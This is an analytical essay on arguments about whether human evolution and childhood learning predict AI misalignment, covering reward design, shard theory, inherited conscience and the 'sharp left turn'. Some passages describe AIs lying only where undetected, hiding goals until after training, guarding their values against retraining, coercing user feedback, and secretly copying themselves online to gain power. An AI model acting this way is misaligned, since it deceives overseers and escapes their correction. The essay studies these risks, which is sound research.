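In the most useful part of the discussion, Bensinger repeated the argument that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. A commenter called 1a3orn answered that designers can make a loss function penalize whatever they choose. If half the training examples concern good conduct, the model is penalized as heavily for bad conduct as for factual errors, and the corrections become finer as it improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will lose points when the right answer is to lie to Nazis. Bensinger then imagined an AI that developers train to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. The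 AI actually wants to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that producing diamonds will help it do so, perhaps because it has guessed what its programmers want. It gets the same training score as an AI that wants diamonds for their own sake.

1a3orn is right about goals that lead to different behaviour in training, and Bensinger is right about goals that lead to the same behaviour. A model's knowledge of human values helps with the first kind, because developers can use it to judge far more behaviour than people could check. Stephen McAleese gave the example of OpenAI's reward model for summaries, which started as a pretrained language model and was then trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. This made knowledge from pretraining part of the training signal. The reward model still couldn't distinguish two AIs that wrote the same summaries for different reasons.

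Other commenters doubted that there is a clear line between predicting and preferring for such a model. One asked what evidence from GPT-4's internals showed that it was only predicting human preferences. Another argued that the model's predictions are its actions, so predicting a helpful answer and giving one are nearly the same thing. These objections fairly challenge confident claims that a model "merely" predicts, but they don't show that it holds the preferences it predicts. A system can give helpful answers in every ordinary conversation and still act differently when it has more power or different opportunities.

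The pessimists also questioned whether models had the right concepts. One of them wanted an AI to value ideas such as corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, and argued that these are missing from the training data because humans don't have those values. Someone replied that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". But honesty appears in many ordinary situations and corrigibility in few, so training may teach honesty more reliably, even if a model can learn the word "corrigibility" from essays.

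A later review of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* judged that the discussion had made essentially no progress. A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main point more narrowly. Language models usually do what their users mean, he argued, so the old fear of an AI that follows instructions so literally that it causes disaster does not apply to them.

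### How much of the third premise is left

This difference weakens premise 3, because humans departed from IGF partly for lack of a concept of it, whereas language models have the corresponding concepts. It also makes humans a narrower counterexample, since they show only that a learner can depart from a goal it could not think about. Premises 1 and 2 are unaffected.

For everyday aims such as honesty, the human failure to value IGF is weak evidence that a trained AI will fail to value them. A better comparison is the human desire for children. Our ancestors had a concept of children that selection could attach desire to, and the result was a widespread but incomplete attachment. A similarly incomplete attachment to honesty would still be alarming in a very powerful AI. Premise 3 is weakened less for contested or unfamiliar aims, since a network may have only a vague or mistaken concept of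 them when training begins. The case for expecting a mismatch then rests mainly on the arguments about proxies that score as well as the intended goal and about learners that understand their training, neither of which depends on the example of humans.

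## Whether modern humans are a deployed system or a new training run

People who cite human evolution usually treat ancestral life as humanity's training and modern life as its deployment, the period when a finished system is in use. On this view, the modern taste for ice cream shows trained behaviour going wrong in new conditions. Pope objects that every modern person learns what to like during their own lifetime, in a world that already contains ice cream. He therefore describes modern humans as products of a new training run, whose tastes are weak evidence of how a finished AI will behave when its surroundings change.

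### Two accounts of ice cream

Yudkowsky said on the Bankless podcast that natural selection built people to want strawberries, honey and the meat of a gazelle they had killed and cooked, but that ice cream suits their taste buds better than any of these. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an alien who knew how human tastes evolved might predict a craving for bear fat with honey and salt flakes. A writer who made the dish in late 2025 found it surprisingly good, so the prediction isn't absurd, but people mostly buy ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing how a mind was trained isn't enough to predict what it will want.

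In Pope's account of the same story, selection favoured reward circuitry that responds to sugar, fat and salt. When a modern person tries ice cream, this circuitry responds and makes them more inclined to seek it out again. Companies can make money from this effect, so they develop foods that produce it as strongly as possible.

In Pope's account, a person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and eats it more often, which is how reinforcement learning is supposed to work. He therefore denies that the taste for ice cream is a case of misgeneralization. A commenter suggested that a real case would be a child who learns from ice cream to like licking cold things, and then licks a metal pole on a freezing day. The child's habit has carried over to a situation that lacks the reward that taught it.

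### One system or two

Pope distinguishes between a trained system that receives new inputs and a fresh system that learns from new data. Suppose a man grows up in Osaka and moves to Lyon at forty. A month later he has changed some of his habits, but he still speaks Japanese and misses the food he grew up with. His identical twin, adopted at birth by a family in Lyon, speaks French and has never missed Japanese food. The man differs far more from his twin than from himself before the move.

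An AI that meets new inputs after training is like the man who moves, because it keeps everything it has learned. Ancestral and modern humans are more like the twins, because selection acts on the instructions for learning, the top of Pope's three levels, and passes on none of the knowledge or values an earlier generation acquired. Pope concludes that treating evolutionary history as humanity's training leads people to expect trained AIs to be less stable and predictable than they are.

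This is a good reason not to use the whole gap between ancestral and modern behaviour as a measure of how far an AI will drift. But ice cream is an awkward example for Pope, because liking it doesn't seem to depend on a new training run. A forager who grew up on honey and gazelle and first tasted ice cream at forty would probably like it immediately, since even newborns prefer sweet liquids. The forager needs only reward circuitry that responds to ice cream and a brain that is still learning.

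Both descriptions are right about different parts of the same person. The reward circuitry is like a deployed system, because selection shaped it on ancestral foods and a modern childhood does not rebuild it. Ice cream is a new input to that old system, but the person's learned tastes come from a new training run. One of Pope's critics thought the reward circuitry mattered more, reasoning that the brain systems that evaluate experiences hold the core values, while the rest of the brain learns how to satisfy them.

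A chatbot's reward model is in a similar position, since training can lead the chatbot to answers unlike any that people rated. Developers often limit the problem by penalizing the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. One participant in a later discussion said that without this penalty, strong training tends to produce junk, such as the same word repeated endlessly. Such junk is clearly not a dangerous plan. Humans, by contrast, used a lot of ingenuity to invent ice cream and video games, which satisfy old reward circuitry in ways that would have been very hard to foresee 100,000 years ago.

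### Not rewarding bad actions

Pope's simple lesson from the ice cream example is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". If nobody had ever been rewarded for eating ice cream, nobody would have learned to seek it. He adds that following this advice may not be easy, because developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward. But he sees no need for the entirely new approach to AI that Yudkowsky thinks the problem requires.

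Matthew Gray asked whether Pope was just proposing to "use the true reward function". Developers can withhold reward from every bad action only if they can already identify every bad action. Gray asked what system would detect, while someone was eating ice cream, that the reward was a mistake and cancel it, and how anyone would train that system. Reinforcement learning can explain the taste for ice cream afterwards, but this did not reassure Gray, because developers who can't predict such failures in advance will build AIs that have them.

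Pope answered that he was arguing that ice cream does not illustrate the failures that matter most for alignment, not proposing a solution. In his view, an AI can acquire a bad behaviour either because training directly rewards it or for some other reason, such as a misleading pattern in the data or a hidden goal that the AI acts on only after training. He puts a liking for ice cream in the first group, because the person was already eating and enjoying it during training. In most scenarios that worry researchers, an AI behaves well in training and badly after release.

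Gray accepted that an AI doing what its training rewards is not a case of inner misalignment. The AI's objective can still be badly chosen, and Gray expects this to be common because developers will choose simple rewards over correct ones. The ice cream example then becomes an example of a badly chosen objective, and Gray's concession does not make that problem smaller.

*Reward Function Design* explains why the problem could be serious for AI that depends mainly on reinforcement learning. If overseers punish an AI whenever they catch it lying or stealing, it gets the same rewards as if they were punishing it for getting caught, so the essay predicts that it will learn to avoid getting caught. In the essay's main example, an AI in a laboratory would love to secretly copy itself onto the internet and amass money and power there, if it could get away with it.

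For example, suppose an AI answers 100 questions where users would prefer a comforting lie to the truth. A true answer earns 1 point, an undetected lie earns 2, and a detected lie loses 10. The overseers can detect lies on 90 of the questions.

| What the AI does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 100 |
| Always lies | −880 |
| Lies only on the 10 questions where overseers can't detect it | 110 |

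Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would not help, because the selective liar never incurs it. The delivery robot's engineers had a milder problem, since heading for post rooms and heading for green doors earned the same score. Here the worse behaviour earns a higher score, so training favours it. But the selective liar needs to know which questions are safe to lie about. An AI that couldn't tell would lose an average of 8.8 points per lie, so it would score best by being honest.

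The calculation also leaves out how an AI comes to try lying. In Pope's account of ice cream, a person has to eat some before the reward can have any effect. An AI that is already honest might never tell the lies that would earn the extra points, so training would never reinforce them. Logan Riggs Smith suggested building on this by giving an AI good values early, along with the ability to recognize experiences that would damage those values. It could then avoid those experiences, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Gray replied that this leaves the two difficult parts unsolved, which are finding the right values and working out which experiences would damage them.

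Pope's moral is therefore sound advice, but it covers only part of the problem. Another commenter pointed out that even if developers never reward a bad action in training, the AI might still discover one later, in a world that looks very different from training. Pope agrees that AIs can behave badly for reasons other than reward.

### Which period counts as training

Gray thinks selection across generations and learning within a lifetime can both be called training. Like Buckman, Gray compares training a language model to evolution, and each conversation to a lifetime. On this comparison, developers who train a model further are running more generations, although they can choose the environments.

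Pope counts only a person's own experiences as training data, and says their ancestors' experiences are no more part of it than a stranger's. On this view, a human life has no separate test period, because people keep learning from their reward circuitry until they die. Pope also argues that developers have more control than evolution, whatever "intent" one reads into that circuitry. Developers can correct a mistaken reward, collect better data or respond to a problem in a model's behaviour while they train it, whereas selection sets up the circuitry before birth and can't make such corrections afterwards.

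Pope also asks why anyone would study the failures of natural selection, a process that was much stupider than human engineers, had fewer tools and made up for this with millions of generations. Gray replies that much of this describes the training of language models too. Gradient descent makes tiny changes an enormous number of times without understanding them, and developers train models to predict text because the data are plentiful, though they mostly want useful answers. Gray wants to know which features of selection caused its mistake and whether AI training shares them.

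Gray's comparison has the same weakness as Buckman's, because a newborn has none of the factual knowledge in a trained model's weights. Pope's comparison avoids this problem, but it has no good human equivalent for a model whose weights no longer change, because people keep learning from reward.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky commented briefly on Pope's March 2023 post. He called it "kinda long" and asked which part was strongest, in case he had time to answer one. He also complained that Pope had answered an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience instead of Yudkowsky's written arguments, and suggested that Pope pick an item from *AGI Ruin*.

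Pope had already done so in an August 2022 post that quoted item 16, on the human departure from inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). That post received less than 5% as many comments in seven months as the new post received in a day. Turner also responded to Yudkowsky's challenge by replying to item 16. Pope explained that he had been working on a much longer rebuttal of every argument for doom he knew, and that limiting himself to the podcast had helped him finish something. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair for some of the topics he had simplified for the podcast, but his argument from evolution there was essentially the same as item 16.

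When Yudkowsky asked which part of Pope's post was strongest, Pope named the section on whether current AI improves itself, but said he would most like a reply about evolution. Yudkowsky replied only about self-improvement. Pope had taken him to mean that AI models do not get better at learning as training goes on, but Yudkowsky said he had meant that GPT-4 does not become smarter each time someone runs it, as a person does over a lifetime. It had not occurred to Pope that anyone would compare a lifetime of learning with a single run of a finished model. He added the correction to his post and argued that the corrected claim was also wrong.

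This misunderstanding came from the same disagreement that divides Pope and Gray. Yudkowsky compared a human life to the use of a finished AI, so he treated modern humans as a deployed system, while Pope compared a human life to training. Yudkowsky's reply did not defend his choice of comparison, so the exchange did little to settle whether ice cream is evidence about AI.

### AI that keeps learning

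The answer depends partly on whether a model's weights change after release. If they stay fixed, reward can't give the released model a new taste the way ice cream gives a person one. The danger after release is that an existing habit will lead to bad behavior in a new situation, as when the child licks the pole. Reward can still produce tastes like the one for ice cream during training before release.

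Many developers retrain their models after release. Pope notes that ChatGPT became much harder to trick into breaking its rules after OpenAI trained it on the tricks people had used. When developers start from the old weights, retraining is more like continuing the earlier training than starting over. Developers choose which conversations to include and how to score them, so they have a chance to notice bad behavior before they reinforce it.

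Developers could also let a model learn continuously. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero updated its weights only after finishing a batch of games, but Pope says DeepMind could have had it learn after individual moves. OpenAI could similarly have trained GPT-4 during conversations, though this would have been more expensive and malicious users might have fed it harmful data. Pope uses these examples to argue that continuous learning is an ordinary engineering option. But they also mean that future AI could resemble humans more closely than GPT-4 did, by encountering new things and learning from reward at the same time.

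David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, have proposed something of this kind. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and criticizes their plan, in which AIs would learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. A tutoring AI, for example, might earn reward when its pupils' marks improve. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to adjust the reward function and correct any misalignment. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal.

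That is close to how Pope describes evolution, as an outer process that adjusts the rewards from which the learner forms its own values. His argument that developers act directly on an AI's values would apply less well to such a system. Its designers would still have a large advantage over selection, because users could correct the reward function many times during the AI's life, while selection adjusts rewards only once a generation.

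The plan's critics doubt that user feedback is good enough for this. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that an AI could raise its score by forcing people to give positive feedback, or by changing people so that they showed more signs of happiness and fewer of distress. It challenges readers to propose any reward function meant to support human well-being, and offers to explain how an AI could exploit it.

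Continuous learning would correct some mistakes and reinforce others. If an AI wrongly expects an action to earn reward, it tries the action, receives no reward and stops. One participant in the discussion of Silver and Sutton's plan argued that goal misgeneralization therefore usually corrects itself in a system that keeps learning. But if an AI imprisons its user and still receives reward, it has no mistaken expectation to correct, and each further reward strengthens the behaviour. People's taste for ice cream lasts through a lifetime of learning in the same way.

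A commenter on Pope's post argued that once AIs act in the real world, developers will be in the same position as evolution, having chosen the source of rewards but not the individual rewards. Another commenter replied that developers could record the events an AI failed to predict, add them to a simulator, and retrain the AI there in batches, instead of letting it learn while it acts. People would then have time to check each update, but the AI would learn more slowly, and they would still have to recognize bad behaviour in the simulator to avoid rewarding it.

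## Whether childhood learning is a better comparison than evolution

Pope and Turner think a person's upbringing is a better guide to AI training than human evolution is, because upbringing, like gradient descent, changes the mind that acquires the values. A child's reward circuitry and experiences correspond to the reward function and training data that developers choose for a network.

In August 2022 Pope said that about 60% of his evidence on how a system's values relate to what it was trained on came from human learning, and 4% from human evolution. The other 36% came from sources including economics, microbial ecology, game theory and machine learning. He said he hadn't considered these weights very deeply. After learning more about the theory of deep learning, he added a note that he had moved much of the weight to current machine-learning results, but he gave no new figures.

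One of his reasons is that the human species evolved only once, while billions of people have grown up, each with slightly different reward circuitry and surroundings. Researchers can also watch people learn and run experiments on them, but nobody knows exactly which pressures made our ancestors intelligent.

"Billions" overstates the evidence, though, because people are so alike. If every pair among *n* observations has correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent observations. With 8 billion people and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 10. The right correlation depends on the question. People vary a lot in whether they grew up with dogs, so they provide plenty of evidence about how that affects a love of dogs, but they share the same basic reward circuitry, so they provide very little about what a mind without it would learn from a human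 childhood. Pope accepts that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds, and replies that a single evolutionary history is an even smaller one. That supports ranking childhood learning above evolution as a comparison, but it doesn't show that childhood learning is a strong one.

Pope also wants developers to copy the way people form values, as he explained on the podcast AXRP (2023). He compared two ways of reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours almost perfectly but misses the texture of the brushstrokes, while a painter making a copy would reproduce some of that texture without thinking about it. Similarly, an AI that formed values as people do might pick up parts of human values that its developers forgot to specify. Daniel Filan, the host, pointed out that a camera offers much finer control. Pope replied that the analogy fails there, because no alternative to deep learning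 works well enough to be the equivalent of the camera.

### The pleasure button

In shard theory, as in Turner's lollipop example, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The thoughts behind the joke then have more influence in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard, and they think a person's values are a collection of shards.

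This process doesn't make the person want reward itself. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate someone's reward circuitry as strongly as possible, but would also kill a relative they love. Most people would refuse to press it, even though pressing it would bring far more reward than refusing. They learned to love the relative long before they heard of the button, and they base their decision on that love. Pope therefore counts people as inner misaligned with their own reward circuitry.

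People's values are closely related to what they found rewarding. A person who grew up with dogs and showed them affection probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that great power would change this. He adds that many people would harm themselves if they could recklessly modify their own minds.

The button is imaginary, like Soares's offers to fitness maximizers, but real choices support the same conclusion. Neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward circuits with electrodes, but they don't do it to themselves. However, one critic of shard theory observed that modern economies sell thousands of milder ways to stimulate those circuits, and that billions of people get caught up in them. Both facts are consistent with shard theory. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug can reject it because of their existing values, but taking it could create a new desire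 that competes with those values.

A commenter objected to calling this misalignment, because selection kept whatever reward signals raised fitness, given how people actually responded to them, and so never required people to maximize reward. This resembles Sotala's complaint about treating fitness as a target. Turner answered that the brain still has a criterion for which behaviour it reinforces, and that the usual arguments about inner misalignment need nothing more. A learner shaped by reward can come to want other things, whether or not that is called misalignment.

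### Misalignment seen billions of times

Yudkowsky treats human evolution as the only relevant case, but Turner argues in *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities* that each person whose values differ from their reward is another, so this has happened "billions of times". He adds that in nearly every way human learning differs from AI training, evolution differs from it more.

Taken alone, Turner's reply supports Yudkowsky's forecast of a mismatch, because it makes a gap between the training signal and learned values look normal. Turner is less worried because he doesn't want an AI to value its reward, since such an AI wouldn't value people. He thinks of reward as a chisel that shapes how a learner thinks. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs rewards it when its front paws first leave the ground, even though slightly raised paws aren't the goal. On this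 view, developers should focus more on which values a reward will produce than on whether it perfectly describes what they want.

Turner also expects an AI with good values to protect them. If an AI came to care about bananas early in training, it would have a reason to steer its later training so that it kept producing bananas. He calls this argument reasonably strong but not airtight. The argument would apply equally well to an AI that cared about fruit in general and had only pretended to care about bananas.

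Pope found the human case encouraging for a different reason. He wrote that inner misalignment is the only process known to have produced human values, so researchers should learn to guide it instead of only trying to prevent it. A commenter replied that the process had never aimed at human values, so although it could presumably produce values again, nobody should expect them to match human ones.

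Turner answered that he and Pope wanted to understand the mechanism and rebuild the important parts, which they thought were fairly simple. He asked the commenter to imagine a second self who had grown up with the rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped. He thought the two would mostly get along and could agree to keep rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another. Blind people also provide some real evidence that values can withstand changes in reward. They presumably miss every reward that depends on sight, yet they don't seem to care less about others. But they still have the rest of the inherited reward circuitry, so they can't show what happens to a learner with none of it.

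Human decency may also depend on nobody having too much power. One sceptic noted that people often treat animals badly, and doubted that someone who had held absolute power since childhood would care much about others. The reply was that the principles behind human concern for others could still apply at greater levels of power, just as the aerodynamics of bird flight apply to aircraft that can lift a ton, though no bird can. Some people care deeply about animals, so concern for the weak is possible, but how reliably it would survive a huge difference in power is unknown.

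Institutions also make adults' good conduct an uncertain measure of what their upbringing made them value. An honest shopkeeper may have learned honesty as a child, but also has a reputation to lose. *Alignment is social* (2025) describes getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others as the fundamental alignment problem of human societies. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems as they do people.

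### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught"

When punished for stealing, sociopaths may learn only not to get caught, but most children acquire at least some real aversion to theft. Alexander asked whether evolution had prepared children to learn this aversion from punishment and, if so, whether AI researchers could find out how.

In his dialogue with Alexander, Yudkowsky answers with the example of animals that grow thicker coats in cold weather. The cold is only a trigger, because the animal has inherited both a way of sensing cold and the instructions for growing fur. An animal of another species could shiver in the same weather without growing any. Growing fur only when it is cold takes more inherited machinery than growing it all the time. Yudkowsky thinks parents similarly trigger the assembly of a conscience from an inherited "parts list", and that a network without those parts would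 not develop a conscience from the same treatment.

He cites the Soviet Union's attempt to raise children to be "New Soviet" people, the ideal citizens of a communist society. He says this training produced ordinary humans because humans lack the parts needed to become the new kind of person.

Alexander suggested that children could learn not to steal without any inherited morality. A five-year-old's brain tries out "never steal" and "steal only if you won't get caught". Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so the second rule keeps leading to punishment. The brain settles on "never steal" and doesn't test it again. Yudkowsky accepted that a child might learn in this way never to press a certain button, even if pressing it was sometimes fine. But he thought children very likely had some inborn equipment for dealing with something as important as theft.

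A small calculation shows what the two explanations imply for AI. Suppose a stolen cookie is worth 1 point, punishment costs 5, and *p* is the chance of getting caught. A theft is then worth 1 − 5*p* on average, which is positive whenever *p* is below 0.2. A child who thinks the chance is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 loses 1.5 points per theft, so "never steal" wins. Alexander's mechanism thus works only while the learner is bad at predicting detection. A very capable AI might predict it well, and would then profit from theft as the selective liar profits from lies. If the child also feels guilt worth −2 whether or not anyone notices, a theft is worth −1 − 5*p*, which is negative however small *p* is. In these terms, Yudkowsky believes that children inherit something like the guilt and that networks don't. (He allows that people may have an imperfect "unless I get caught" exception as well,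 since children test what they can get away with.)

Alexander then asked why engineers couldn't study how evolution built this machinery and give an AI the same design. Yudkowsky replied that no loss function would turn a huge network into something like an evolved human with a compact genome and a childhood. Several readers thought he had missed Alexander's point, which was that engineers would write the inherited part into the training code, where they already specify the network's layout and rewards, rather than rely on gradient descent to discover it.

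A better objection is that nobody knows what to write, and Yudkowsky raised it himself when he said nobody could explain how genetic wiring instructions build empathy. But he didn't think an explanation would save anyone, because he expects so many things to go wrong with AI that it wouldn't be enough for one or even three of them to go as they do in ordinary children. That judgement comes from his wider case for pessimism, and the facts about children neither support nor undermine it.

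### The evidence for inherited moral machinery

Yudkowsky gives little evidence in the dialogue for the confidence he expresses. He says that children in fairly bad situations can still develop empathy, but adds that he has not seen very formal experiments and is no expert on the relevant child psychology.

The Soviet case has no control group, and it differs from AI training in who controls the rewards. Byrnes, who agrees that children have strong inborn motives, points out that parents and teachers control only part of what a child finds rewarding. A Soviet teacher could praise a child for sharing but couldn't decide how good the praise felt. If a child's own brain rewards defiant thoughts, it may do so hundreds of times a day, far more often than any adult can punish them. AI developers write the reward function themselves. The Soviet failure is therefore some evidence that people aren't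 blank slates, but little evidence about learners whose inborn motives someone else can choose. Byrnes adds that the two cases become more alike if developers can't read an AI's thoughts well enough to reward the right ones.

Yudkowsky's other specific example is the Wason selection task. Four cards have a number on one side and a colour on the other, and their visible sides show 3, 8, red and brown. People have to say which cards would test the rule that every even number has red on its back. The answer is the 8 and the brown card, and most people get it wrong. They do much better when the cards describe drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that humans have an inherited ability to detect cheats. They argued that familiarity couldn't explain the result, because people also did badly with a familiar rule about taking the subway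 in Boston.

Byrnes thinks the drinking rule is easy because anyone could guess it after hearing the words "alcohol" and "under 18", whereas nobody could guess the rule about Boston. He proposed a test with a rule against putting your hands on a hot stove, which involves no cheating. A commenter tried this on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. The model failed the standard version in all 10 attempts and solved the stove version in 9 out of 10. A language model has no evolved cheat detector, so learning alone can produce this kind of difference. However, the model had learned from human writing, and 20 attempts can't settle how people solve these problems.

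Behaviour genetics is of limited help to either side. A critic argued that shard theory neglects evidence that people's values are partly heritable. One of the theory's authors replied with a rough guess that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said the theory was about how genes have that influence. Heritability measures differences between people, so it can't reveal inherited traits that everyone shares. Genes build human eyes, but they explain almost none of the variation in how many eyes people are born with. A universal capacity for guilt would be just as hard to detect in heritability studies.

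Neuroscience offers more direct evidence. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, starts in a random state and learns from experience. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that this second part sets the goals and reward signals that shape the first part's learning. This account is compatible with both Pope's learned values and Yudkowsky's parts list, because the parts could be inborn rewards.

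It also raises a problem, which Byrnes addresses in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). An insult makes people angry, but the cortex learns what an insult is, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Something must connect the learned concept to the inborn reaction. Byrnes's proposal combines simple visual detectors in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, with learning in the amygdala and signals from the brainstem that direct attention. Roughly, crude inborn detectors would help the brain identify which of its learned patterns concern other people, so that inborn reactions could attach to them.

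*Social drives 1* divides one proposed circuit into four kinds of reward. "Sympathy Reward" concerns how other people feel, and "Approval Reward" concerns what they think of us. The other two, "Schadenfreude Reward" and "Provocation Reward", belong to the spiteful side of human nature. Byrnes thinks that social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking about. That would explain how a child alone in a kitchen could feel bad about stealing a cookie just by imagining a parent's disappointment. This bad feeling is the guilt term in the calculation above.

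Byrnes's theory is still a sketch. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader argued that Approval Reward could explain why people keep enforcing a norm but not why they started, especially for harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes. Byrnes replied with a two-step account in which other motives come first. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he offers his examples as illustrations of the kind of mechanism researchers should look for, not as complete or accurate accounts. If he is broadly right, Yudkowsky is correct that children rely on special inherited equipment, and Alexander is correct that engineers might copy it, though they don't yet have a specification to work from. Byrnes spent four months trying to apply these ideas to AI, and wrote in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that the results badly needed scrutiny.

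### Learning by imitation

Language models also learn in a way that children don't. Pope emphasizes that brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reward learning to direct the result. Byrnes objects in *Foom & Doom 2* that prediction has a different effect in a language model. When a model learns in pretraining that a certain letter comes next, it also learns to produce that letter. But a child who learns to predict that a classmate will steal doesn't automatically start stealing.

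A language model can therefore learn honest behaviour from honest writing without having anything like guilt or a wish for approval. One commenter on Turner's post thought people also learn most of their values through language, and that inborn drives make them care about the words. If so, pretraining supplies much of a human upbringing but not the drives. Their absence matters most for an AI that learns mainly from reward, because imitation does less to keep it from stealing when stealing is rewarded.

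## Whether a sudden gain in ability leaves trained values behind

Soares's "sharp left turn" is the prediction that an AI's abilities will rise suddenly and its trained values will fail. The first could happen without the second, so evidence that AI is improving fast doesn't settle whether its values will last. Pope's April 2023 post mainly argues against the prediction of a sudden rise. He attributes humanity's rise to a cause that he thinks AI development lacks.

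### Why abilities might carry over further than values

Soares expects some team to train an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without training it on its most impressive feats. His example is the Moon landing, which human brains made possible though natural selection never favoured our ancestors for skill at building rockets. Machines also took humans far beyond the trend among other animals in flying speed, altitude and weight carried. He thinks human wants did not move towards inclusive genetic fitness at the same time.

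*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates the difference with two inherited traits that no longer work as they used to. A rush of adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers, but it can make a student do worse in a maths test. Students notice this and try to stay calm because they want to pass. People also know that contraception separates sex from reproduction, but few feel any need to correct their desire for sex. People fix a faulty ability because it gets in the way of something they want, but they judge their wants by other wants they already have.

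The essay predicts the same for AI. Suppose flawed training data taught a model that the answer to a logarithm problem almost always starts with 2. When its simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm gives wrong results, the model can trace the error to this hunch and stop trusting it. Now suppose that training meant to make the model kind also taught it to want users to depend on it. No simulation fails because of that desire, so whether the model gives it up depends on its other desires. This extends Yudkowsky's argument that reality corrects false beliefs but not misplaced values, by adding that a model can keep correcting its abilities after training without help from developers. An AI could also want to have the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that wish.

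Soares isn't reassured when language models answer moral questions well. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a chimpanzee made clever enough to understand IGF would be more likely than an equally clever squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat only to increase its IGF. He admits that this makes his view inconvenient to test, since most of the warning signs he would expect have already appeared and sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. Until then, his expectation of a sudden rise in ability relies heavily on the human example, so Pope's explanation of it matters.

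### Pope's explanation from culture

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but culture passes on part of what people learn. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that this alone explains humanity's sudden rise, because brains learn much faster than genes change.

His calculation assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative. A generation of 20 years lasts about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection makes one. If only 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, that leaves

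1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The calculation treats one brain update as worth as much as one generation of selection, though Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more. These inputs are guesses, and much of what any one person learns is something their neighbours already know. But the estimate would have to be about 100,000 times too high before genes caught up.

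On this account, selection gradually gave human brains an enormous capacity for learning, but this didn't matter much while each generation had to start from scratch. Once people could pass on some of what they learned, progress looked like a leap, although no individual brain had suddenly become much better.

Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the weights it produces. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's design used as much computation as the final run. One method of two-level training used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner process, but later researchers removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance. Developers train each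 new model from scratch, but with so much more computation than the last one that reusing the earlier training would add little.

A reader of the post pointed out that humans seem to have made at least two leaps, first when they pulled ahead of other hominins and much later when farming societies pulled ahead of other human groups. Pope's account fits the earlier leap better. Larger populations, and eventually writing, would have let farmers preserve more of what they learned, but then the human rise was a series of accelerations rather than the result of removing a single obstacle.

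### What a repeat would require

For AI to make a sharp left turn by the same mechanism, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build an inner learner whose own training signal makes no mention of human values.
2. Give that learner about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer process that built it.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

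Pope thinks even a developer who cares only about ability would have no sensible reason to build a learner in which one part updates about a billion times more often than the rest. Anyone who fears having built one by accident can check the system for such a part.

Byrnes suggested in a comment that the AI industry might meet Pope's three conditions. Companies copy whatever does best on benchmarks, so competition between them acts as a weak outer process, and each training run is a far more powerful inner one. He added that some companies would let a run finish before testing it properly for safety. Pope answered that no developer was about to get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than every previous one. Byrnes thought this missed the point, because a better algorithm could also give a model important new abilities. Pope agreed that such jumps were more likely, but said they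 would not have the same cause as the human one. His conditions therefore rule out a repeat of the human jump, but not other sudden improvements in AI.

Pope accepts two ways that AI ability could rise quickly. AIs could contribute to AI research, which would speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than people did. They could also seek out their own training data, for example by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would suddenly produce a learner thousands of times faster than any before it. Researchers can also study both in today's systems, before the stakes are high.

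### Whether alignment methods would survive

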